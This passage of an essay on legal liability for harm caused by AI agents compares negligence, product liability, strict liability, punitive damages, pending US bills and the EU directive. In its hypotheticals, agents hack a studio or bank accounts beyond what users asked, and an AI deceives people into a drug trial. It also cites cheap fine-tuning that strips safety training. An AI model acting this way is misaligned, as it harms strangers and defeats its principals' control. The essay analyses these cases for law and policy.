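The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would bring a similar rule to other states and bar courts from treating an AI model as a legal person. It goes further than AB 316 because it would also treat the developer as a product manufacturer, giving the victim a specific party to sue.

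### Grounds for shifting blame

With the AI ruled out, the developer is the obvious first candidate for blame because it chose the training and the safeguards. Four considerations can shift some or all of that blame to the deployer or the user.

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A developer can fix a model for all its customers at once. But a hospital that uses the model as an agent decides whether it may edit prescriptions, and can withdraw that permission in a minute. The party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply may therefore differ from case to case, even for the same model.

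Developers and deployers can foresee different harms. The developer may have seen the same misbehaviour at ten other clients, while only the hospital using the system knows that a particular field in its records controls a drug dose. A clear warning moves responsibility towards a client that ignores it, but a vague notice that "AI can make mistakes" should not, because the client can't tell from it what to do differently.

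A client that modifies a model may create the fault itself. The Future of Life Institute's bill would stop treating the developer as the manufacturer once a third party had "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make a deployer liable if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use.

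The word "unforeseeably" matters because many developers sell a service that lets clients retrain a model on their own data, so they can hardly claim that they didn't foresee such changes. "Substantially" is hard to measure because a small modification can have a large effect. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and a court that measured this modification by its size would have called it trivial.

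A user's responsibility depends partly on what they asked the agent to do. If a user asks an agent to steal from someone, the user is the obvious person to pay. If the user asks for a place in a fitness class and the agent hacks the studio, the user is much less to blame. An instruction to get a place "whatever it takes" falls in between. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that an agent also receives standing instructions from its developer, and may receive others from websites or other agents, so any one person's instruction may explain only part of what happened.

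### Should the person who instructs the agent answer for it?

Some people would put most of the responsibility on the person or business that sets an AI agent to work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge, and separate offences for knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. It would leave developers responsible for harm to the public and for systemic risks. A federal policy framework that The Fulcrum summarised in 2026 would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools.

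This argument is persuasive for deliberate misuse, because a user can easily avoid asking for a crime, whereas the developer may be unable to block every disguised request. It is less persuasive for mistakes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* questions whether individuals and small businesses without technical expertise should bear all the risks of work they hand to an AI, including errors they could not have spotted. Most of them could not pay for a large loss. The law is unsettled. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it was unclear whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

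The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever deploys a model liable without any finding of fault, and extending this to criminal liability for companies. This has the advantage of working for open-weight models, whose developers cannot control how others run them. A developer that runs the model itself would be liable, but if a small firm runs it, the rule gives the developer little reason to repair the model.

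### Proposals to make developers answer

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). According to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

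*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have put forward a narrower bill about hacking that would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. According to Stanciuc, the test for developers is whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A failure to set reasonable limits would be much easier for a victim to prove than recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

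| Proposal | Who answers | What the victim has to show besides harm |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | No carelessness |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Developer of a frontier model; deployers and distributors may share | A defect in the model |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and those who deploy agents, for hacking | Recklessness, or a lack of reasonable limits |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer after substantial modification or intentional misuse | Depends on the claim, such as defective design or failure to warn |
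| No-fault liability for deployers | Whoever deploys the model | No carelessness |

The CLAIM Act draft is the simplest for a stranger to use, because the families in the example case would not have to show that skipping the $20 million precaution was unreasonable. At the Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, the law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, although he thinks existing state law is flexible enough to handle many cases. Under strict liability, a developer might pay for harm that a client could have prevented more easily. Letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless client would answer much of this objection.

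The Future of Life Institute's bill would build on existing state product liability law. Courts have been unsure whether software is a product, but in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. The bill would settle the question only for general-purpose models that could cause death or serious injury if uncontrolled and whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. The developer in the example case is mid-sized and may never have trained a model that large. If it built its agent on a bigger company's model, the bill would target the bigger company first, even if the mid-sized firm's own software was at fault.

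The bill's summary also gives two inconsistent accounts of who is liable, and a legislature would have to choose between them. In one place it states that only frontier developers are liable, and in another that distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable with them.

### Joint and several liability

When several companies contribute to one harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of them. The company that pays can then claim the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, and a victim who cannot collect from one of them loses that share.

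The rule matters most when one of the liable companies is bankrupt, because the other companies, rather than the victim, then bear its share of the loss. This makes sense for AI because a deployer could have checked whether the developer was solvent, while a victim outside the supply chain could not. A business that might have to pay its supplier's share also has a good reason to ask about the supplier's insurance before signing a contract.

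Joint and several liability can be harsh. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt when her fiancé rammed her vehicle on a go-kart ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. Florida's Supreme Court made Disney pay 86% of the damages, its own share plus the fiancé's. Florida later abolished the rule for most cases, and many other states have restricted it. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for grief and suffering.

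A hospital might reasonably refuse to use an AI agent if it expects to pay all the damages for an accident that is only 1% its fault. A compromise would make companies liable for the full amount only if their share of fault is above a minimum, such as 10%. A family whose relative died at a hospital below that minimum would bear the risk that the developer is bankrupt.

### Contracts that move the developer's share

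Developers can also shift losses to clients by contract. An indemnity is a client's promise to repay the developer for claims that others bring against the developer. A cap limits what the client can recover from the developer. In software contracts, the cap is often the client's fees over the previous year. Neither clause stops a third party from suing the developer, but an indemnity may make the client pay in the end.

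In support of a separate strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that frontier developers use such contracts to push liability onto small companies that can do little to test or repair the model. Its product liability bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

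The complaint is strongest against indemnities for injuries to strangers. They remove the developer's reason to prevent a harm that perhaps only the developer can prevent, and a small client usually can't negotiate the terms. Liability caps between large companies are easier to defend. A bank may be making a sensible bargain if it accepts a cap in return for a lower price and insures itself against losses above the cap. Many US courts already let contracts between businesses determine who bears purely financial losses.

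### Dividing the $4 billion

In the example case, suppose the families claim $30 million for each of the three deaths, close to what Chicago juries have awarded families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight. Their claims total $90 million, and the other $3.91 billion is the clients' own loss. The developer can pay $1 billion. Assume at first that no contract limits anyone's claim.

In the first scenario, the fault is in the agent, and all 500 clients followed the manual. In the second, the manual required a person to approve irreversible actions, and every client switched that step off to save time. A court finds the clients 80% at fault and the developer, which still skipped its precaution, 20%. The deaths occurred at three clients that can pay their share.

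| | Careful clients | Clients switched off approval |
|---|---|---|
| Developer owes | $4 billion | $800 million |
| Developer pays | $1 billion | $800 million |
| Clients bear, including what they owe the families | $2.93 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Families receive | $22.5 million | $90 million |
| Families go without | $67.5 million | nothing |

If the clients were careful, the developer is insolvent and pays 25 cents on the dollar for every claim. Joint and several liability does not help the families, because nobody else is at fault. The AI LEAD Act might help them. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent. Because this developer is insolvent, the three clients might have to stay in the case even though they did nothing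 wrong.

If contracts cap each client's recovery at $100,000, the developer owes the clients $50 million in total and the families $90 million. It can pay both in full, and the clients bear the remaining $3.86 billion of their losses. Banning caps would help the clients, but it would make the families compete with 500 businesses for the same $1 billion. A legislature that bans caps should therefore require a bankrupt developer to pay for deaths and injuries first.

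If the clients switched off the approval step, the developer can pay its share, so the remaining risk is that a client is insolvent. Suppose one of the three deaths occurred at a small clinic that is now bankrupt and uninsured. Under several liability, the victim's family receives only the developer's 20%, or $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the full $30 million and has a worthless claim against the clinic for $24 million. Its total bill rises to $824 million, which it can still afford.

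The $800 million figure also depends on the state. California reduces a careless claimant's damages in proportion to its fault, so the clients can recover 20% of their own losses, or $782 million. In most US states, a claimant who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. There the developer would owe only its $18 million share of the families' claims, unless it also had to pay a bankrupt client's share. In states that still allow recovery at exactly 50% fault, raising a client's share of the fault from 50% to 51% cuts its claim from half its loss to zero, a difference of almost $2 billion across all 500 clients.

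## What standard the developer is judged by

Before a court can divide the $4 billion, it has to decide whether the developer owes anything, which depends on the legal test. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer was careless, and in a product liability claim, that the agent was defective. If the law treats the developer's work as abnormally dangerous, the victim mainly has to show that the agent caused the harm.

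### Negligence

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. When a precaution would reduce a risk without removing it, its burden should be compared with the expected loss it would prevent.

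In the example case, a 1% yearly chance of losing $4 billion is an expected loss of $40 million a year. The precaution would have cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to $16 million. It would have saved $24 million a year and cost $20 million, so the developer was negligent to omit it. But if the developer's expert persuaded the jury that the precaution would have cut the chance only to 0.5%, the saving would be $20 million, the same as the cost, and the families could lose.

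The families also have to prove causation, which in a civil case means showing that the precaution would probably have prevented the deaths. It prevents six in ten such events, which is just enough. If the missing precaution had instead cost $10 million and cut the chance from 1% to 0.6%, it would have saved $16 million a year, so omitting it would clearly have been careless. But it would have prevented only four in ten such events, so a court could find that the deaths would probably have happened anyway.

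Courts seldom have numbers like these, so they look at what careful companies do. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, courts treat a breach of a safety statute or an industry standard as strong evidence of negligence. The AI industry has few settled standards, and many of the experts who could testify about them have close ties to the companies. But a developer can't rely on the excuse that nobody else took the precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

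Victims can sometimes prove carelessness without knowing what went on inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court might draw the same inference if an agent meant to book appointments changed patients' drug doses.

Developers usually answer that they could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI made this argument about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They think a court could plausibly hold the developer liable, since it arguably could have foreseen the hacking even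 though neither it nor the user predicted it. They also warn that foreseeability is a "nebulous and pliable" idea, which judges sometimes use to spare a defendant they think it would be unfair to hold liable.

A company that studies its model's dangers creates a record that victims can use against it, so it may prefer to study less. Ignorance is not a complete defence, because a court can find that a reasonable developer would have investigated the risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document those risks, and that the record count as evidence of care.

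### When the developer cannot pay

The developer in the example case can pay at most $1 billion, so its own expected costs are much lower than the expected loss to everyone.

| Expected cost per year | Whole loss ($4 billion) | Developer's share (at most $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $40 million | $10 million |
| With the precaution | $16 million | $4 million |
| Saving | $24 million | $6 million |

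The precaution costs the developer $20 million a year and, by reducing the risk, saves it only $6 million. Under negligence law, a developer that took proper care also owes nothing if the event happens anyway, which saves it the remaining $4 million. The developer is still $10 million a year better off without the precaution. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

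Under negligence, the precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if the developer could pay at least $2 billion. That threshold rises to $3.3 billion under strict liability, because the developer would have to pay even after taking care. Strict liability therefore doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, and in this example makes it somewhat worse.

Deterrence is weaker still because courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. If a court excluded all the clients' losses, the developer would owe only the families' $90 million, and the expected cost of skipping the precaution would fall to $900,000 a year. Victims also can't always prove negligence. If the developer expected them to succeed half the time, it would only break even on the precaution, even if it could pay the full $4 billion.

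AI companies do run out of money. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Dupré also reports that the company had trouble earning revenue, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

The largest developers could easily pay for the example case. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so $4 billion is roughly two weeks' profit. But at $30 million per death, $100 billion covers only about 3,300 deaths, and even $1 trillion would cover only about 33,000. A pandemic started with an AI's help could kill far more people than that. Judges may also avoid bankrupting a company, since they sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", according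 to van der Merwe and colleagues.

### Product defect

In a product liability claim, the victim has to prove that the AI is a product, that it was defective when the developer supplied it, and that the defect caused the harm. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked bolt, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is usually a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. In some states, a design is also defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Finally, a product can be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger.

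Manufacturing defects rarely matter for AI, because copies of a model are normally identical. Most claims concern the design, and the test for a design defect can be close to negligence. In the example case, the alternative design is the same agent with the precaution, and a jury would again weigh $20 million against $24 million. The consumer-expectations test is better for victims when nobody foresaw the behaviour, because it depends on how safe people expected the agent to be rather than on what its developer could have known.

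A victim may struggle to say what is wrong with the design of a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. This is a serious problem for a victim who claims that the developer should have trained the model differently, because an expert might have to train another model to show that it would have been safer. The problem is less serious when an agent causes the harm, because an approval step, a limit on permissions or a filter is ordinary software around the model, and the victim can point to its absence as the defect.

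The developer can argue that the client altered or misused the agent, or that nobody knew how to build a safer one at the time. It can also deny that the agent is a product.

### What courts have decided since Garcia

The product question has come up in several lawsuits about chatbots. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the Character.AI app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within" it (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment. *The Warning Label*, a blog post by scenarica, reports that the case later settled together with others in four states, before any appeals court could review the ruling. Because it is an early ruling by a trial judge, other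 courts don't have to follow it.

OpenAI is now fighting over the same question in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge ordered on 3 February 2026 that a group of lawsuits against the company be coordinated. There were twelve, according to National Law Review, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". If the court agrees that it is a service, the plaintiffs will probably lose their product claims but not their negligence claims. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, pleads both strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI answered, among other things, that Adam had violated its terms of use, which the family's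 lawyer called "disturbing", according to ThePrint.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the university shooting. The company argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that one victim's family also claims negligent entrustment. That claim usually concerns someone who lends a car or a gun to a person who is plainly unfit to have it.

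Other rulings have dealt with narrower points:

- In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge found that parallel cases in state court would not resolve all the claims. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.
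- The same month, a California judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to the woman suing it (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).
- In July, Google failed to escape a suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation law does not require the AI to be a product.

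None of these rulings found a developer negligent or a model defective, and all of them concern what a chatbot told someone. A developer whose agent corrupts hospital records would have a much weaker free-speech defence, because the harm comes from an action. It could still argue that it sells a service rather than a product, since clients pay for access to an agent on its servers.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity

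People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers have to pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, the same way. Developers could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had been careful. They could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because Weil's rule covers only foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. But once a court accepts that models can act against their makers' wishes, a new form of such behaviour should fall within the rule.

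The main advantage of strict liability is that it covers the risk that remains after the developer has taken care, which in the example case is $16 million a year in expected damages. Clients and strangers bear that risk under negligence, but a developer rich enough to pay for everything would bear it under strict liability. Running the agent carefully would then cost the developer $36 million a year in precautions and expected damages. If the agent isn't worth that much, the developer should keep it off the market until it is safer.

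In negligence cases, courts rarely consider whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity at all. Weil gives the example of a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court might examine how a developer tested its model without considering whether the developer should have released a model it poorly understood.

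Existing doctrine fits this proposal poorly. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Only a few companies train frontier models, which helps Weil's case. But the example developer could remove 60% of its risk with a known precaution, and courts rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

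Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts usually don't apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. For AI, this could perversely mean that a developer that runs a model on its own servers is strictly liable, while one that publishes the weights and can never recall them is not. A legislature would have to write the rule differently to avoid this.

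The other main objection is over-deterrence. AI benefits many people who never pay the developer, so a company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Weil replies that if the benefits are large enough, customers will pay higher prices to cover the liability. This is a good answer for benefits to customers, but not for benefits to other people, such as scientists who build on a discovery that somebody else made with the model.

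Under strict liability, a company also decides whether to release a model based on its own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release may then be those that most underestimate the risk, and would require every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever it believes about its model.

### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

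Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no court to hear the case. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Weil imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the incident also shows that the AI is willing to deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do much worse.

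Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L beyond what the developer can pay, and that n near misses happen for every catastrophe. If the developer pays L ÷ n in punitive damages after each near miss, it will on average have paid for the whole risk. The developer must be able to afford each payment, so the largest loss the method can handle is about n times what the developer can pay. In Weil's examples, the method would be powerful if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but probably too weak for the most extreme risks if there were only 10.

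In the example case, the developer could not pay $3 billion of the loss. Suppose its agent has 50 small failures, each affecting one client, for every large failure that affects all 500. A court would add $60 million in punitive damages to each small failure. Without the precaution, the developer should expect one small failure every two years, or $30 million a year in punitive damages. If the precaution also prevents 60% of the small failures, expected punitive damages fall to $12 million a year. The precaution therefore saves the developer $18 million a year in punitive damages and $6 million in ordinary damages from the large failure. This total of $24 million gives a developer that can pay only $1 billion a reason to spend the $20 million.

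Nobody knows the real ratio of small failures to large ones. If the court thought there were 10 small failures for every large one, each small failure would cost $300 million instead of $60 million. The trigger is also vague, because the court has to decide whether a small failure revealed a larger danger at all. Weil concedes that courts would need better methods for estimating such risks and wants technical researchers to develop them.

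A developer could also learn to prevent the small failures without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil answered this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He said the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small failures and the catastrophe are linked, so that developers pay most for failures whose prevention would also prevent the catastrophe. That is the right principle, but the court would have to estimate the strength of that link as well. A developer that expects to pay $60 million for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it.

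American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would award them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $60 million is 7.5 times a client's $8 million loss, but an award of $300 million is 37.5 times that loss. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests that legislatures announce such damages before the first case arises, require developers to carry insurance and put part of the money into an AI safety fund.

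If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

### The bills and the European directive

Several legislatures have tried to choose a standard for AI instead of leaving it to the courts.

| Measure | What the victim must prove besides harm and causation | Who can sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | That the harm was catastrophic and came from a frontier model | Victims and the state attorney general | Model bill for US states |
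| AI LEAD Act | A defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product | Individuals, groups, and state and federal attorneys general | Senate bill from 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, which a court can sometimes presume | Individuals, but not companies | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act* comes closest to Weil's first proposal. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers could not use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. The bill has no punitive damages for near misses, so it would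 not solve the judgment-proof problem.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* argues that proving negligence is an "impossible burden" when the evidence is inside the developers' labs (Future of Life Institute, 2026). "Impossible" is too strong, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can infer fault from what happened. But proving negligence might well be too expensive for a family with one claim.

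The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims' families would have to prove negligence or a defect if 99 people were killed, but not if 100 were. The bill also adds up the deaths caused by all of one developer's models over 12 months, so many separate suicides caused by chatbots could together count as catastrophic harm. The example case might not qualify, for the same reasons as under the FRONTIER Act.

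The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Durbin and Hawley) has no such threshold, so the families could use it. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, and states could still give victims stronger protection. The Senate draft that Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 has similar liability rules but goes further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), victims would not have to show that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". That would help victims if nobody knows how to make a safe version of a dangerous AI.

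The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers software, including AI, and applies regardless of fault. The law firm Covington (2025) expects it to increase the number of claims. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume whichever of these the victim shows is likely. The company then has to prove otherwise. If nobody foresaw the behaviour, a developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may matter a great deal for AI, but countries can depart from it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will exclude it and Germany will largely keep it.

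The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, which the EU corrected from 9 December. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting it. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress.

If the example case happened in Europe, the directive would help the three families but not the 500 client organisations, because it compensates only individuals. The organisations would have to bring a contract claim or prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, partly through a rebuttable presumption that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after failing to get agreement.

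In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and let the state attorney general sue them. While the bill was pending, Anthropic proposed holding a developer liable only if a catastrophe occurred and the company's safety plan fell short of best practice. Weil objected that best practice might not be good enough, since nobody yet knew how to make such models safe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The ARCH Act has the same weakness because it covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run.

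### Relying on existing law

Bessent and others around the US administration would rather use existing liability law than write new safety rules. They have a reasonable case. Negligence law already protects everyone a developer foreseeably puts at risk, and courts can adapt it to new technology without waiting for Congress. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think an industry would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

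State consumer-protection law can also apply to developers without a ruling that their AI is a product. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate state courts, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed ChatGPT was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits also raise concerns about rogue agents, and that Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

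Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. All these suits are at an early stage. Even if the states win, much of the money may go to them rather than to the people harmed, who would still need to bring their own lawsuits.

Critics of relying on existing law point out that it develops slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years to reach judgment and that most viable claims settle first, as *Garcia* did, so developers have few precedents for how careful they should be. If they had to choose between regulation and liability, Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for putting liability first instead, but also argues that courts and legislatures should strengthen it considerably.

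The senators who want new liability for hacking by rogue agents argue that it would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for replacing chatbot companies' voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care.

Relying on existing law also means keeping it in place. The federal policy framework that would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools could take away claims that victims can bring today, possibly including the claims of the families suing over the Florida State University shooting.

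## What government safety approval does to liability

It can seem unfair to blame a developer for harm from a system that a government tested and judged safe, since the developer did what officials asked. How such approval affects liability is becoming a practical question because a leading developer now wants approvals of this kind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed modelling AI regulation on the FAA, with compulsory testing of the most powerful models.

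Government safety approval need not protect a company from lawsuits. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but Boeing still had to pay the families of crash victims. A legislature that sets up an approval system for AI has to decide separately how approval affects liability.

### Five effects an approval can have

Existing law offers a range of answers:

1. No effect. A company with a valid permit to use dynamite is still strictly liable for the damage it does.
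2. Evidence of care. In most US states, a jury deciding whether a product was defective may consider that it met the government's standard, but may still find that the standard was too low.
3. A rebuttable presumption of care. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if a federal agency approved the product before sale. The victim can overcome this by showing that the agency's standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer misled it.
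4. A cap on damages. The company is liable, but only up to a fixed amount.
5. Full immunity. Until its legislature repealed the rule in 2023, Michigan barred nearly all product liability suits over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

Suppose a government agency tested and approved the agent in the example case. The tests did not reveal the fault, and the agency's standard did not mention the precaution that the developer skipped. All 500 clients followed the manual, so only the developer can be at fault. The cap below, $500 million, is invented, and everyone with a claim receives the same percentage of their loss.

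| Effect of approval | What the families have to show | Developer pays | Families receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carelessness or a defect | $1 billion | $22.5 million |
| Evidence of care | The same, to a jury that knows of the approval | $1 billion or nothing | $22.5 million or nothing |
| Rebuttable presumption | Enough evidence to overcome the presumption | $1 billion or nothing | $22.5 million or nothing |
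| Cap of $500 million | Carelessness or a defect | $500 million | $11.25 million |
| Full immunity | They have no claim | Nothing | Nothing |

A cap matters only if it is below what the developer could pay, so a $1 billion cap would change nothing here. Even under the $500 million cap, the families would receive their full $90 million if the law required claims for deaths to be paid before claims for business losses.

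The victim in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of care adds less than it seems to. It makes a difference if the victim needs stronger evidence than usual to overcome it, or if it stops a court from inferring carelessness from the event itself. An email in which an engineer recommended the $20 million precaution would probably overcome the presumption, but families who could not get the email might lose.

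Even an approval that counts only as evidence can weaken deterrence. A developer able to pay the full $4 billion breaks even on the precaution if victims win half the time. If the approval led juries to side with victims less often than that, skipping the precaution would be cheaper than taking it.

### Medical devices and medicines

The US Supreme Court has ruled in opposite ways for two kinds of product on whether approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protects a manufacturer from injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), an FDA-approved balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The Court voted eight to one to throw out the claims that the catheter's design and label were unsafe. A 1976 federal law forbids states to set safety requirements for medical devices that differ from the FDA's, and the Court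 treated a jury's verdict as such a requirement. It reasoned that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA weighs both.

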